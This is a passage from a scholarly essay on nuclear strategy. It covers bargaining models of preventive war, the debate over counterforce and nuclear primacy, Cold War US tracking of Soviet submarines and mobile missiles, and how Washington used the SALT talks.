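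However, c measures the cost of war relative to the value of what is in dispute. If a war would cost five times as much as a border province is worth, c is 5, but it falls to 0.5, low enough for an attack, when the dispute is over something ten times as valuable. Jervis's exception for a government that expects peace to be even worse than war fits the model, because what that government stands to lose is so valuable that c is low.

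### Adding a disarming strike

Now suppose a first strike by the declining state would prevent retaliation with probability s. War costs the state 5 if the enemy retaliates and 0.1 if not, so the expected cost is c = 5(1 − s) + 0.1s. The table gives the difference between its payoff from attacking and the best payoff it could hope for by waiting, when retaliation costs 5 and when it costs 50.

| Chance of preventing retaliation (s) | Retaliation costs 5 | Retaliation costs 50 |
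|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.40 | −49.40 |
| 0.50 | −1.95 | −24.45 |
| 0.80 | −0.48 | −9.48 |
| 0.90 | +0.01 | −4.49 |
| 0.99 | +0.30 | just above 0 |

An attack is worthwhile only if s exceeds about 0.90, or about 0.99 if the loss from retaliation is 50. A force can therefore be quite vulnerable and still deter. An attacker with a 46 per cent chance of sinking all fifteen of an enemy's submarines, as in the earlier example, would be far short of either threshold. Whether AI could raise s that high depends on the technical details of the forces involved. The calculation assumes that leaders care only about the average result. Leaders who worry more about the worst case would want better odds before attacking.

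By a similar calculation, the threat of retaliation protects the declining state after it has fallen behind. Suppose it refuses to give up any of the second prize. The rising state would now win a war with probability 0.7, but if it faced the same retaliation costing 5, it would need about a 0.88 chance of preventing that retaliation for an attack to be worthwhile.

A disarming strike that only lowered the cost of war would not cause war. If the declining state's chance of winning stayed at 0.8 in both periods, even a war costing 0.1 would give it 1.5, while waiting could give it as much as 1.7. Fearon likewise found that lower costs for an attacker narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to war but do not eliminate it.

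The danger is greater if striking first also improves the odds of winning. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. No settlement is safe if attacking first, rather than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power. As Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) describe his argument, a state must either strike first or let the advantage pass to its opponent. But the difference between two probabilities cannot exceed 1, so no first-strike advantage can make every settlement unsafe if the combined costs exceed 1. The attacker would also have to be fairly sure of preventing retaliation.

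### Peace without good terms

A state that will not fight can still lose almost everything in a negotiation. With c = 5, the declining state prefers peace even if the rising state offers it nothing in either period, because its payoff would be 0, compared with −3.4 from war. The payoff of 1 for waiting was the most it could get.

In Powell's model, the more destructive a war would be, the wider the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If a state would win with probability p and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize, both sides prefer peace whenever the state's share lies between p(1 − d) and p(1 − d) + d, a range of width d.

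| Share of the prize that war destroys | Acceptable shares if p = 0.8 | Acceptable shares if p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.27 to 0.37 |
| 90 per cent | 0.08 to 0.98 | 0.03 to 0.93 |
| Everything | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

If war would destroy little of the prize, a state whose chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.3 must accept a much smaller share. The same fall hardly changes which divisions both states prefer to war if war would destroy nine-tenths of the prize. This supports Jervis's claim that the military balance should matter less under stalemate. But both states then prefer almost any division to war.

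In the worked example, the rising state takes the whole second prize only because it makes the final offer. If the declining state made the final offer and war would cost its rival 5 as well, the declining state could take everything, with the same forces and the same odds of winning. Real negotiations have no fixed final offer. The side that convinces its opponent that it will not give way gets better terms, so the outcome depends on resolve. Jervis and Waltz expected the defender to have more resolve. Only evidence from real attempts at coercion, not the model, can show whether they were right.

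Uncertainty about resolve may help the weaker state. In another of Fearon's models, a state makes a demand without knowing how willing its opponent is to fight. If war would hurt the state making the demand enough, and it cannot rule out an opponent willing to fight over very little, it demands no more than its military strength would justify. It would demand more if it knew that its opponent dreaded war.

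The weaker state can also lose ground gradually. Powell describes a model in which territory is a source of military power, so each concession makes the next one harder to refuse. If no single concession changes the balance abruptly, the states never fight. The stronger state keeps making demands that its rival is just willing to accept, and the rival could give up a great deal without ever preferring war to the next concession.

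### What the model leaves out

The model treats each state as a single actor with accurate beliefs, but real leaders act on their estimate of s. A government that estimates s at 0.95 will attack even if the true value is 0.5. Its expected payoff is then −0.95, when it might have had peace.

When a state underestimates its rival, the rival may be unable to correct the mistake. In 1904 Russian leaders refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because they thought Japan too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew its own army's quality, but Fearon argues that the Russians would not have believed mere claims of strength, and that Japan could have ruined its war plans by explaining them. A state that has found a way to track submarines, or a better way to hide them, has the same reason for secrecy.

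A leader may also gain from a war that harms the country. Powell shows that a faction may choose war if victory would make it more likely to stay in power. The faction has less reason to do so as war becomes more destructive, because it would have less left to control.

Armed forces cost nothing in the illustration, but a state might go to war to avoid paying to deter its rival forever. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. With c = 5, however, war would be worthwhile for this reason only if the expected savings exceeded 4.4, more than twice the value of the two prizes combined.

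The model excludes accidental wars, because every war in it begins with a decision to attack. Chance may matter even when leaders choose war. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads.

The model also has only one kind of war. Suppose instead that the declining state could fight a limited war that would cost 0.1 if it stayed limited and 5 if it became nuclear, and that winning it would settle both periods. The state would then do better by fighting if the chance of escalation was below about 10 per cent, or about 1 per cent if nuclear war cost 50. Jervis and Glaser answered the stability-instability paradox by pointing out that this chance is never zero. In this example, however, the risk of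 escalation prevents a limited war only if leaders believe it exceeds the threshold.

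## The critics' first claim: stalemate is hard to reach and can be undone

The bargaining model treated the chance of preventing retaliation as a fixed number, and revolution theorists expect it to stay low between great powers. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press dispute this in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), as does Brendan Rittenhouse Green in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a study of the superpowers' nuclear competition in the 1970s. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, both books argue that the survivability of nuclear forces has varied over time, and Green adds that it differed between the superpowers and between types of weapon. If they are right, a state can reach stalemate and later lose it, and a state that lags in technology is most at risk of losing it.

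### What a small arsenal deters

Vieluf's (2021) review of Lieber and Press's book lists four standards of deterrence that they compare. Existential deterrence requires only that a state have nuclear weapons, and minimum deterrence requires a small force that might survive an attack. Assured retaliation requires confidence that some warheads would get through, and assured destruction requires enough of them to ruin the attacker's society. Lieber and Press conclude that the standard a state must meet depends on its adversary. According to *Just Like Yesterday?*, they think a state can count on avoiding nuclear attack only if its force would survive "any conceivable disarming strike".

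Lieber and Press accept that weaker forces deter in peacetime, when even a small chance of retaliation can discourage an attack. But once a war begins, a vulnerable arsenal becomes a prime target. The small Soviet force of the 1950s made American aggression less likely, but it also greatly increased the damage the Soviet Union would have suffered in a war. They apply the same reasoning to China's historically small arsenal, which China is now enlarging.

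Suppose a state has ten exposed warheads. Its rival has a 70 per cent chance of destroying them all in a first strike, but if the strike fails, three will survive and hit the rival's cities. If the rival strikes first, then, an average of 0.9 warheads will hit it. In peacetime the rival might see only a 1 per cent chance that the state will ever launch its ten. Waiting would then mean an average of 0.1 warheads, which is much safer. If the two are already fighting and the state is losing, the rival might put that chance at 50 per cent, and the average from waiting would rise to five. Striking first becomes less dangerous than waiting once the chance passes 9 per cent. However, the rival could also lower the chance by halting its advance, as revolution theorists would expect.

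### Models of a disarming strike

In *The End of MAD?*, an article about the aftermath of the Cold War, Lieber and Press (2006) first argued that stalemate was ending. They used a simple nuclear exchange model, which estimates how many of one side's weapons would survive an attack by the other. They concluded that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning it could conceivably destroy all the long-range nuclear forces of Russia or China in a first strike. American weapons had steadily improved, while Russia had 39 per cent fewer long-range bombers, 58 per cent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union once had. China was modernising very slowly.

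The result also depended on the low readiness of the Russian and Chinese forces. A government that feared an attack could send more submarines to sea and move its mobile missiles out of garrison, so a strike that might work in peacetime could fail in a crisis. Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, objected that Lieber and Press relied on questionable assumptions about the state of Russia's forces. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that Russian commentators had called the argument illogical, badly founded and irresponsible.

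In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Lieber and Press turned from Russia's decline to changes in technology that affect every nuclear state. States protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them, or building more than an enemy can destroy. Lieber and Press argued that greater accuracy was defeating hardening, better sensors were defeating concealment, and arms reductions since the Cold War had left fewer weapons to destroy.

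Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, summarises Lieber and Press's calculations. In 1985, roughly a quarter of American land-based missiles and nearly all submarine-launched ones would have exploded too far from a hardened silo to destroy it. By 2017 some would still have failed in flight, but none would have missed. Lieber and Press put a submarine-launched warhead's chance of destroying a silo at about 9 per cent in 1985 and about 80 per cent in 2017. If each warhead's success were independent of the others', an attacker that fired two such warheads at each of 200 silos could expect about 166 silos to survive at the 1985 odds and eight at the 2017 odds.

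Firing two warheads at one silo used to be difficult because of "fratricide", in which the explosion of one warhead destroys or deflects the next. This mattered most when the first warhead missed, since its explosion would leave the silo intact and endanger the second warhead. An accurate warhead either destroys the silo or fails on the way, and if it fails, the second has a clear path. Accuracy also allows an attacker to use smaller warheads and explode them high enough to avoid most fallout. This would greatly reduce civilian deaths, and Lieber and Press worry that it would make a first strike more tempting.

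Their evidence on hidden forces is weaker. They modelled sensor coverage of North Korea's road network and argued that the country's mobile missiles were vulnerable. But Ludvik points out that they concede in a footnote that the result does not carry over directly to countries as large as Russia and China. For submarines, they had to rely on Cold War data about Soviet boats, because governments keep the performance of modern ones secret. *New Era or New Error?* (Snyder and Pelopidas 2019) complained that they had given no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines. These findings therefore give a state whose missiles sit mainly in silos much more reason to worry than one with a modern submarine fleet.

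### How the United States tracked Soviet forces

The Cold War provides better evidence because some of the intelligence records are now public. Long and Green (2015) used these records in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* to argue that American intelligence on Soviet nuclear forces was far better than most experts believed. They took no position on whether an American first strike would have succeeded at any particular time.

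In the 1950s the US Air Force was targeting Soviet bomber bases, though most RAND strategists assumed that the United States could not find them in such a large and secretive country. Interviewers in a programme called Wringer questioned more than 300,000 people who had returned from the Soviet Union after the war, including prisoners and German scientists, and spy planes photographed the airfields. From the summer of 1960, satellites photographed the whole country. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this intelligence, wrote that year that Soviet crews needed six to eight hours just to load their bombers, which made the bombers "sitting ducks".

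Submarines did not at first solve this problem for the Soviet Union. The early boats' missiles had such short ranges that the boats had to sail into the Atlantic to threaten the United States, passing through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Navy had laid a network of underwater microphones there and elsewhere. At a certain depth, changes in temperature and pressure bend sound waves back towards the same layer of water, so the sound travels hundreds of miles with little loss. The microphones showed roughly where a submarine was, and a quiet American submarine or a patrol aircraft then found it. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, which sailors later called "the happy time", some American crews followed a Soviet boat for its entire patrol, and in 1970 alone they collided with the boats they were following at least three times.

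The Soviet Navy ended this period in the 1970s by introducing Delta-class submarines, whose missiles could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. Soviet ships and aircraft could protect the submarines there, and the water was too shallow for the sound layer that the microphones depended on. The Americans responded by picking up submarines as they left port, towing long sonar arrays behind surface ships, and preparing microphones that they could lay quickly in a crisis. They also reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables on the seabed in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk.

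Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled feeling confident that the Navy could do "something quite serious" to the Soviet missile submarines at very short notice. His statement supports the claim that the Navy could have threatened a substantial part of the Soviet submarine force, but it doesn't show that the Navy could have found every boat at once. One missed submarine could have destroyed many cities.

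Mobile missiles were a harder problem. The Soviet Union deployed its first road-mobile intercontinental missile, the SS-25, in 1985. In July of that year, President Reagan ordered an urgent programme to make such missiles vulnerable. According to a declassified history of the National Security Agency, which intercepts and decodes foreign communications, the goal was the ability to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Even an attack that destroyed 75 per cent would have left a quarter of the missiles.

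Long and Green describe several ways to find the missiles. A launcher travels with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, all of which may use radios. Satellites could locate a radio signal only to within several kilometres, but decoded messages could give a far more precise location once analysts had learned which field site a code name referred to. Analysts could also rule out many roads, because an SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons.

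The Air Force would then have had to bombard the area before the launcher moved away. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within 3 kilometres. Thirty minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere in an area about 44 times as large as one warhead covers, compared with less than twice as large after six minutes. Roads and rough terrain would narrow the search in both cases. The Air Force therefore studied how to redirect its missiles quickly, and by 1988 it had found a way to retarget ten of them in just under twelve minutes. It also began developing a stealthy drone to watch the launchers continuously, but cancelled it after the Cold War ended.

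Nobody outside the government can say how close the programme came to its goal, because censors removed two pages about it from the agency's history. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praised Long and Green's research but expected their opponents to object to its frequent use of "likely", "could have" and "suggestive".

American intelligence also looked for ways to stop the order to retaliate. According to one account that Long and Green cite, the United States discovered a flaw that would have let it block orders from the Soviet high command to its missile forces, submarines and bombers. The Soviets apparently corrected it later. Green argues that even a temporary block would help, because it would give the attacker's other weapons time to destroy more of the enemy's force. Missile defences might then stop a small and disorganised response. The plan would be fragile, because each part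 depends on the success of the one before it.

### When a technological lag becomes a nuclear one

The Delta submarine kept the Soviet deterrent safe, or at least safer, but only because Soviet engineers could build a longer-range missile. A state that could not build one would have kept sending its submarines past American underwater microphones.

In the bargaining model, nuclear retaliation protects a declining state however weak its army has become. But if a rival can use its larger economy and better technology to find the declining state's weapons, that protection weakens too. Suppose a state has 50 mobile missiles, each with a 60 per cent chance of surviving an attack, so it can expect 30 to survive. If better tracking cuts the chance to 10 per cent, it can expect only five to survive, and would need 300 missiles to expect 30 survivors. Hiding the original 50 better may be cheaper,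 but it requires engineers and intelligence officers who understand what the rival can now see.

Relative gains would then matter to security again. Ludvik thinks the great powers can keep highly survivable forces as long as they are willing to bear the cost, but that smaller nuclear states may be unable to. Britain and France fall somewhere between these two groups. *The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) explains that they built forces large enough to penetrate Moscow's missile defences without trying to match Russia's arsenal. The same article warns that widespread sensors and large-scale data analysis could expose even moving missiles and submarines. That would undermine the smaller powers' reason for keeping their arsenals small.

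### How defenders have kept up

The Cold War evidence can also support the revolution theorists. The Soviet Union moved its submarines to protected waters and apparently repaired its communications. American success against one generation of weapons did not guarantee success against the next. A defender also has an easier task than an attacker because it needs to save only part of its force.

Skeptics of counterforce often point to the 1991 Gulf War. American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, and nobody could confirm that they had destroyed a single one. The nuclear policy analyst James Acton cited this record when he argued that a well-prepared enemy's mobile missiles remain extremely hard to find.

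Long and Green reply that the United States had barely studied Iraq's launch sites before the war. The Scud weighed less than half as much as an SS-25, and the pilots carried conventional bombs, so they had to locate each launcher precisely. The pilots also took few risks, since the missiles were inaccurate and could not reach the United States. The Iraqis avoided interception by sending orders through couriers and landlines. A nuclear state could do the same, but its launchers would have to stay near cables or meet couriers at set times, and an attack on the capital might leave them without orders. The state could let local commanders decide when to launch, but one of them might then launch without good reason. A state can therefore hide its launchers from a more capable rival, but doing so may make an accidental war more likely.

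The record of past crises also supports the defenders. Ludvik finds that strong states considered disarming attacks on small nuclear powers, but no great power capable of a first strike launched one in a crisis with such a state. He attributes this to several causes, including the weaker side's conventional forces, alliances, norms and geography. It was often doubtful that the small powers' nuclear forces could survive an attack, so these cases suggest that a state can remain safe for some time without a secure second strike. They don't show that every leader thought a disarming strike was impossible.

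Fear of a few surviving warheads may have been enough to deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, a book chapter published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes an optimistic school that expects even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly, because even a small chance of retaliation is frightening. Boyd, in *Revealed Preference and the Minimum Requirements of Nuclear Deterrence*, points out that American policy is inconsistent, because leaders treat a single nuclear attack by terrorists as intolerable yet maintain forces for first strikes that might provoke much worse retaliation. Either they would not carry out such a strike, or they would accept some nuclear damage if they thought the alternative was worse.

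### Whether limiting damage has political value

An attacker that destroys 90 per cent of its enemy's weapons has failed to disarm it but may have saved millions of its own people. The two camps disagree about whether the ability to limit damage in this way brings any advantage before a war starts.

The political scientist Jasen Castillo accepts Green's evidence that the United States greatly improved its ability to limit damage in the 1970s. In *The Cold Comfort of Mutually Assured Destruction* (2021), he concludes that the United States might have escaped assured destruction but not assured retaliation. Cold War studies estimated tens of millions of casualties on each side even from limited attacks, and he suspects that they underestimated the effects of mass fires. He therefore doubts that the United States gained much bargaining power. Jervis's test of victory leads to the same conclusion.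 If an American first strike had cut deaths from 100 million to 20 million, the difference would have been enormous, but fighting would have made sense only if conceding was worse than losing 20 million people.

But a state may gain from limiting damage even if it would never choose all-out war, because crises are partly contests over who will accept more risk. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and each would lose 50 in a nuclear war. If each expects the other to give way unless war breaks out first, the first will stand firm as long as the chance of war is below about 2 per cent, and the second as long as it is below about 6 per cent. If the first state halves its losses from war, its limit rises only to about 4 per cent. It would have to cut them by two-thirds to match the second. If both sides cared equally about the dispute, even a modest reduction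 would give it an advantage. The value of limiting only some of the damage depends on how unequal the stakes are, and on whether leaders can judge such small risks.

Paul Nitze, who advised American presidents of both parties on nuclear policy for four decades, thought the advantage was real. He thought a threat to destroy Soviet cities in response to an attack on Western Europe was not credible, because carrying it out would have been suicidal. He wanted enough counterforce to convince Moscow that it could not win a nuclear war. His argument applies best to a state that has promised to defend distant allies. Castillo suspects that the arms race would have been much less intense if the United States had not relied on nuclear weapons to protect Europe, so a state that wants only to protect its own territory needs damage limitation less.

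Some evidence suggests that leaders cared about nuclear advantage. Long and Green note that Kennedy ordered officials to draft a first-strike plan after satellite photographs showed that the Soviets had no operational missile force. They also cite historians who found that his administration believed it had a nuclear advantage until shortly before his death and based policy on that belief. But scholars disagree about whether the advantage existed. Richard Betts argues that the United States could never have limited Soviet retaliation after its nuclear monopoly ended, while Press thinks it could have until the early 1960s. Long and Green add that comparing warhead counts is a poor way to settle such questions, because superiority depends much more on whether a state can find its enemy's weapons.

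Partial success also creates new dangers. Under assured destruction, striking first is futile because the attacker will still be ruined. Castillo points out that if only retaliation is assured, striking first may reduce the damage, and both sides know it. The weaker state then has reason to scatter its weapons or let more officers launch them. To the stronger state, those precautions may look like preparations for an attack, and its chance to strike successfully is disappearing. A state that falls behind can therefore keep enough warheads to deter a deliberate attack in peacetime and still be less safe in a crisis than before.

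### Whether rivals thought they could escape

Milne's *Hope Springs Eternal* (2017) used archival evidence to examine whether American and Soviet officials thought mutual vulnerability would last. She found no clear or constant consensus in either government that it would. Both governments kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability by building new weapons or changing their nuclear strategy.

Milne's findings support the critics' account of how governments behave, but not necessarily their explanation for it. She believes that the technical basis for a highly durable balance was in place by the early to mid-1960s. If so, the superpowers spent decades trying to escape an inescapable stalemate, as Jervis said at the time. But the US Navy's best years against Soviet submarines came later, which suggests that the balance was less durable than it looked. The two views can be partly reconciled because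 the Soviet Union had other weapons that might have survived while its submarines were vulnerable. American officials could have been right that parts of the Soviet force were exposed but still wrong to hope that they could destroy enough of the whole force.

Milne also interviewed experts and former officials from the United States and China. Both sides seemed to think the two countries were mutually vulnerable but were unsure whether this would last. She calculated that the United States might still be able to reduce its losses under certain conditions, because its forces were so much larger. China has since been building up its arsenal. In 2022, as *Just Like Yesterday?* notes, the US Department of Defense estimated that China would probably have about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

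## The critics' second claim: competition pays even when stalemate holds

Green believes the United States came close to escaping nuclear stalemate during the Cold War but never did. In a roundtable on his book in the *Texas National Security Review*, he argues that the attempt still brought benefits that American leaders thought justified the effort. Nuclear competition can reassure allies, and it can discourage a rival from starting crises, draw the rival's money into fields where it spends less efficiently, and lead it to adjust its diplomacy. A state that falls behind may lose these benefits even if its second-strike forces stay secure.

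### Reassuring allies

A government that promises to defend an ally has to convince others that it would risk its own cities to do so. The political scientist Paul Avey notes in *Just Like Yesterday?* that Gavin believes few allies would have trusted such a promise if the United States had settled for nuclear parity with the Soviet Union.

In *History and the Unanswered Questions of the Nuclear Age*, Gavin uses West Germany to show how far a promise of this kind can shape strategy. In the early and mid-1950s, NATO could not defend Western Europe without West German troops and industry, but neither the Soviet Union nor West Germany's neighbours would accept a West German bomb. The West Germans would not join a plan in which NATO fell back to France and left their country as a nuclear battlefield, so NATO had to defend them at the border with East Germany or beyond it. Gavin argues that this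 called for striking Soviet nuclear forces very early in a war, which required a huge list of targets and advance permission for commanders to launch. He traces that strategy to the terms on which West Germany would cooperate, whereas scholars have often blamed the American military's fondness for offensive weapons.

Because the Soviet Union had little ability to retaliate against American territory in those years, the case explains why a state might build far more than its own defence requires, but not why it would do so under stalemate. The SS-20, a Soviet missile aimed at Western Europe in the late 1970s, is a better test. Castillo recalls that officials in the Carter administration first concluded that it posed no threat, because NATO had other nuclear forces in Europe to counter it. The allies, especially West Germany, then persuaded them that it needed an urgent response.

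Green accepts that this reason to compete disappears for a state that has nobody else to defend. He advises anyone who wants to avoid a new arms race to look for commitments the United States could give up. He thinks it is no coincidence that Glaser also favours ending American support for Taiwan.

### Imposing costs on a rival

Green uses "efficient competition" to mean being better than a rival at producing military power in some part of the military balance. According to Avey's review, he thinks it strengthens deterrence in general, diverts the enemy's resources and can force changes in its grand strategy. Suppose a state spends $1 billion on finding its rival's submarines, and the rival has to spend $3 billion to make them as safe as they were. Neither side can disarm the other, just as before, but the rival has $3 billion less for tanks, ships or foreign aid. If the rival's economy is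 half the size of the state's, it has given up six times as large a share of its income.

Green argues that competition can draw an enemy's forces away from more threatening tasks. The American hunt for Soviet submarines may have done this, since it gave the Soviet Navy a reason to keep its newer boats near home, where other ships and aircraft had to guard them. In the roundtable, the political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out that keeping Soviet submarines farther from the American coast would also have given the United States more warning of their missiles, and so more time to get its bombers and command aircraft into the air. A threat to the Soviet second strike may therefore have made the American one safer. Green accepts that this can happen but adds that the older Yankee-class submarines, which threatened those bombers, never stopped patrolling.

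Gavin describes the evidence from the Soviet side as limited but quite revealing. It suggests that Soviet officials saw the United States trying to gain meaningful superiority in the 1970s and 1980s and worried because they had neither the technology nor the money to match it. He leaves open whether Washington set out to drain Soviet resources or was simply being cautious.

A rival that trusted its second-strike forces could ignore such a challenge and save its money. Efficient competition works only on a government that fears for its forces or its standing with others, so it depends partly on the critics' first claim, that stalemate is reversible. It also favours the state with the better technology, so a state that has fallen behind is more likely to be its target than to practise it.

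### Pursuing aims beyond survival

Revolution theorists reason that security is a state's first goal, so a secure state should compete less. Bell (2021) concludes the opposite in *Nuclear Reactions*, because a secure state still has other goals and nuclear weapons give it more freedom to pursue them. He lists six kinds of behaviour that these weapons can make easier: aggression, expansion, acting independently of an ally, strengthening allies, standing firm in disputes, and compromise.

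A state's choice among these depends on its circumstances. In Bell's account, a state at war or facing a serious threat to its territory uses nuclear weapons to strengthen its position against that enemy. A safer state that relies on a stronger ally uses them to become less dependent. If its power is rising, it also tries to expand its influence, and if its power is declining, it tries to hold on to what it has.

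Britain in the 1950s was such a declining state. It faced no serious threat to its territory and had American protection. Churchill's scientific adviser had warned him that without its own bombs the country might become "a second-class nation armed with inferior weapons". Bell finds that Britain used its new weapons to reassure weaker allies in Asia, the Middle East and Europe, some of which doubted that it could still come to their aid. It also resisted challenges to its position more firmly and paid less attention to American wishes.

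Britain was falling behind, and it feared losing influence more than being conquered. Bell's evidence supports his claim that states remain ambitious even when they are secure. It gives less support to the claim that further competition brings benefits, because he is describing what changed when Britain first acquired nuclear weapons, and Britain never tried to match either superpower's arsenal.

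### Hedging against a rival who rejects stalemate

Stalemate restrains a government only if the government believes the stalemate exists. Green points out that false beliefs can even be an advantage in a crisis. A state that wrongly thinks it could win has every reason to stand firm, when recognizing that nobody can win would give it strong reasons to back down.

In the earlier crisis example, a state that valued the dispute at 1 and would lose 50 in a nuclear war stood firm as long as the chance of war was below about 2 per cent. If it wrongly believed that shelters and a first strike would hold its losses to 10, it would stand firm up to a chance of about 9 per cent. A better-informed rival with the same stake must then give way or run a risk that it knows is too high.

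American officials had some reason to worry about this. The Soviet Union built deep shelters for thousands of party officials. According to a declassified 1975 intelligence estimate, which Sagan quotes from Green's book, the Soviets probably expected civil defence to save a political and economic leadership and help the country survive. Nitze had a similar worry about Soviet missiles. *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter of *America's Cold Warrior*, recounts that he thought the United States had signalled it would stop at parity, but that the Soviet build-up was ambiguous. It might also stop at parity, or it might be aimed at the ability to win a nuclear war, and for years the two would have looked much the same.

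One response is to build forces that leave the rival certain it would lose. Another is to adopt a doctrine for fighting a nuclear war, to seem equally willing to take risks. Green prefers the first because both sides can see a real technical advantage. He describes the second as a competition in storytelling, which left the United States with elaborate doctrines that had little connection to what its weapons could do.

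Either response can also make the problem worse. Avey notes that Soviet officials could understandably have doubted that Americans believed in stalemate, because the United States had tried for so long to overcome the Soviet deterrent. Each government, by taking precautions, gave the other evidence that it was preparing to win.

### How Washington used the SALT talks

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over nuclear weapons throughout the 1970s in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). If both governments had accepted stalemate, they should have easily agreed on deep limits and saved money. But Green observes in *The Revolution that Failed* that a decade of intense talks achieved little more than caps at very high numbers, with the possible exception of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences.

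In *Comparative Constitutional Fitness*, a chapter of the same book, Green (2020) concedes that the hope of an advantage in some future crisis seems too weak a reason on its own for such a costly competition. He adds that governments also consider how well their political and economic systems suit a particular contest. *Variable MADness*, an essay by one of his co-authors, describes the Soviet Union as reasonably well suited to the early Cold War, because it was highly militarised and rich in natural resources, but poorly suited to the later competition.

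According to Sagan's summary of the book, American leaders feared that a democracy could not keep up with a command economy in numbers of missiles. They were more confident about technology, so they used SALT to limit the numbers without restricting their own improvements in quality. A contributor to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11*, another set of reviews, writes that Green's theory correctly predicted both choices.

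The most important of these improvements was the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV), which lets one missile carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. Suppose an agreement allows one side 1,000 missiles and the other 1,500. If the first side puts three warheads on each missile and the second puts one, the first side has 3,000 warheads, twice as many as the second, despite having fewer missiles.

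American officials understood this. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), Soviet factories were building 200 to 300 new missiles a year during the first round of talks. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, later called MIRVs "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers". MIRVs could also overwhelm missile defences. The 1972 treaty largely removed that reason for building them, but the United States kept deploying them.

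Washington also invested in accuracy, stealth, cruise missiles and anti-submarine warfare while it was signing agreements on numbers of weapons. Gavin thinks it was seeking a massive superiority in quality through these programmes, and appeared to achieve it. Avey adds, citing Green's evidence, that Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter all used arms control to hold off domestic pressure to limit the competition.

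The advantage in warheads did not last. Castillo writes that by the mid-1970s American officials feared the Soviets had gained more from the first agreement, because they were putting MIRVs on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. In the example above, the second side could put six warheads on each of 500 heavy missiles and keep one on each of the rest. It would then have 4,000 warheads to the first side's 3,000, and the limit on missiles would favour it.

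The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is harder to interpret. It does not prove that Nixon had accepted mutual vulnerability, although a government determined to escape stalemate would seem to have little reason to give up most of its defences. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims that such agreements can serve (disarmament, stability and advantage) and concludes that the Nixon administration combined several of them in this treaty. Nixon also wanted an agreement before the 1972 election.

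### Pressure, error or strategy

Revolution theorists knew that Washington was ignoring their advice, and they usually blamed military organisations, defence contractors, hawkish politicians or habits of thought left over from earlier wars. The critics answer that leaders competed because they had good reasons to. The private records of presidents and their advisers should look different depending on which explanation is right.

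| Explanation | What the records should contain |
|---|---|
| Domestic pressure | Leaders privately accept stalemate, but the armed services, industry or Congress force them to build more |
| Outdated thinking | Leaders want to compete, but they do not connect military advantage to a political aim, and contrary evidence does not move them |
| Rational competition | Leaders want to compete, name the benefits they expect and concentrate on what their country does well; the rival then changes its behaviour as they hoped |

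Green tested his theory against American policy from 1969 to 1979. His cases cover arms control under Nixon, the weapons that Nixon and Ford bought, their plans for using them, and Carter's nuclear forces. He concluded in the roundtable that civilian leaders wanted an arms race, and that domestic interests resisted it more often than they drove it. He looked for signs that the defence industry had influenced the White House or Congress and found few, though the historian Jayita Sarkar suspects that his framework gives business too small a role.

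Nuclear war plans are a good example of what he means. In 1974 a presidential directive called for limited nuclear strikes that would at first spare Soviet leaders and major cities, so that the United States could use the threat of destroying them to end the war. The military preferred its existing plan for a single all-out attack, and Green found that officers repeatedly delayed and deflected what the civilians wanted. Castillo notes that when the Carter administration produced a still more ambitious strategy, the Joint Chiefs of Staff complained that they lacked the forces to carry it out.

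Sagan thinks the military's resistance to civilian policy shows that it had more power than Green allows. In the 1980s, two officials discovered that the targeting staff had defined "city" so oddly that every major Soviet city would have been destroyed even if the president had ordered the military to spare them. Green replies that this supports his case, because the officers were obstructing a more competitive policy. It is strange, though, to count such a plan as the restrained option. Still, both men agree that the demand for limited nuclear war came from civilians, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that generals forced competition on reluctant presidents.

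The archives are less helpful in separating good reasons from bad ones, because a leader can sincerely want a worthless advantage. The official statements that Jervis criticised as apolitical can support either reading. Harold Brown's 1968 testimony and the secret White House memorandum of 1972 both compared how the two countries would fare after a nuclear war. Melvin Laird, Nixon's Secretary of Defense, made the same comparison in a passage that Jervis also quotes. He told Congress in February 1972 that American and Soviet forces would be essentially equivalent only if, among other things, the Soviet Union could not do considerably more damage to cities and industry than the United States could.

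Taken literally, Laird's standard has odd results. Forces would fail it if a war destroyed forty American cities and twenty Soviet ones, but would pass if a war destroyed a hundred in each country.

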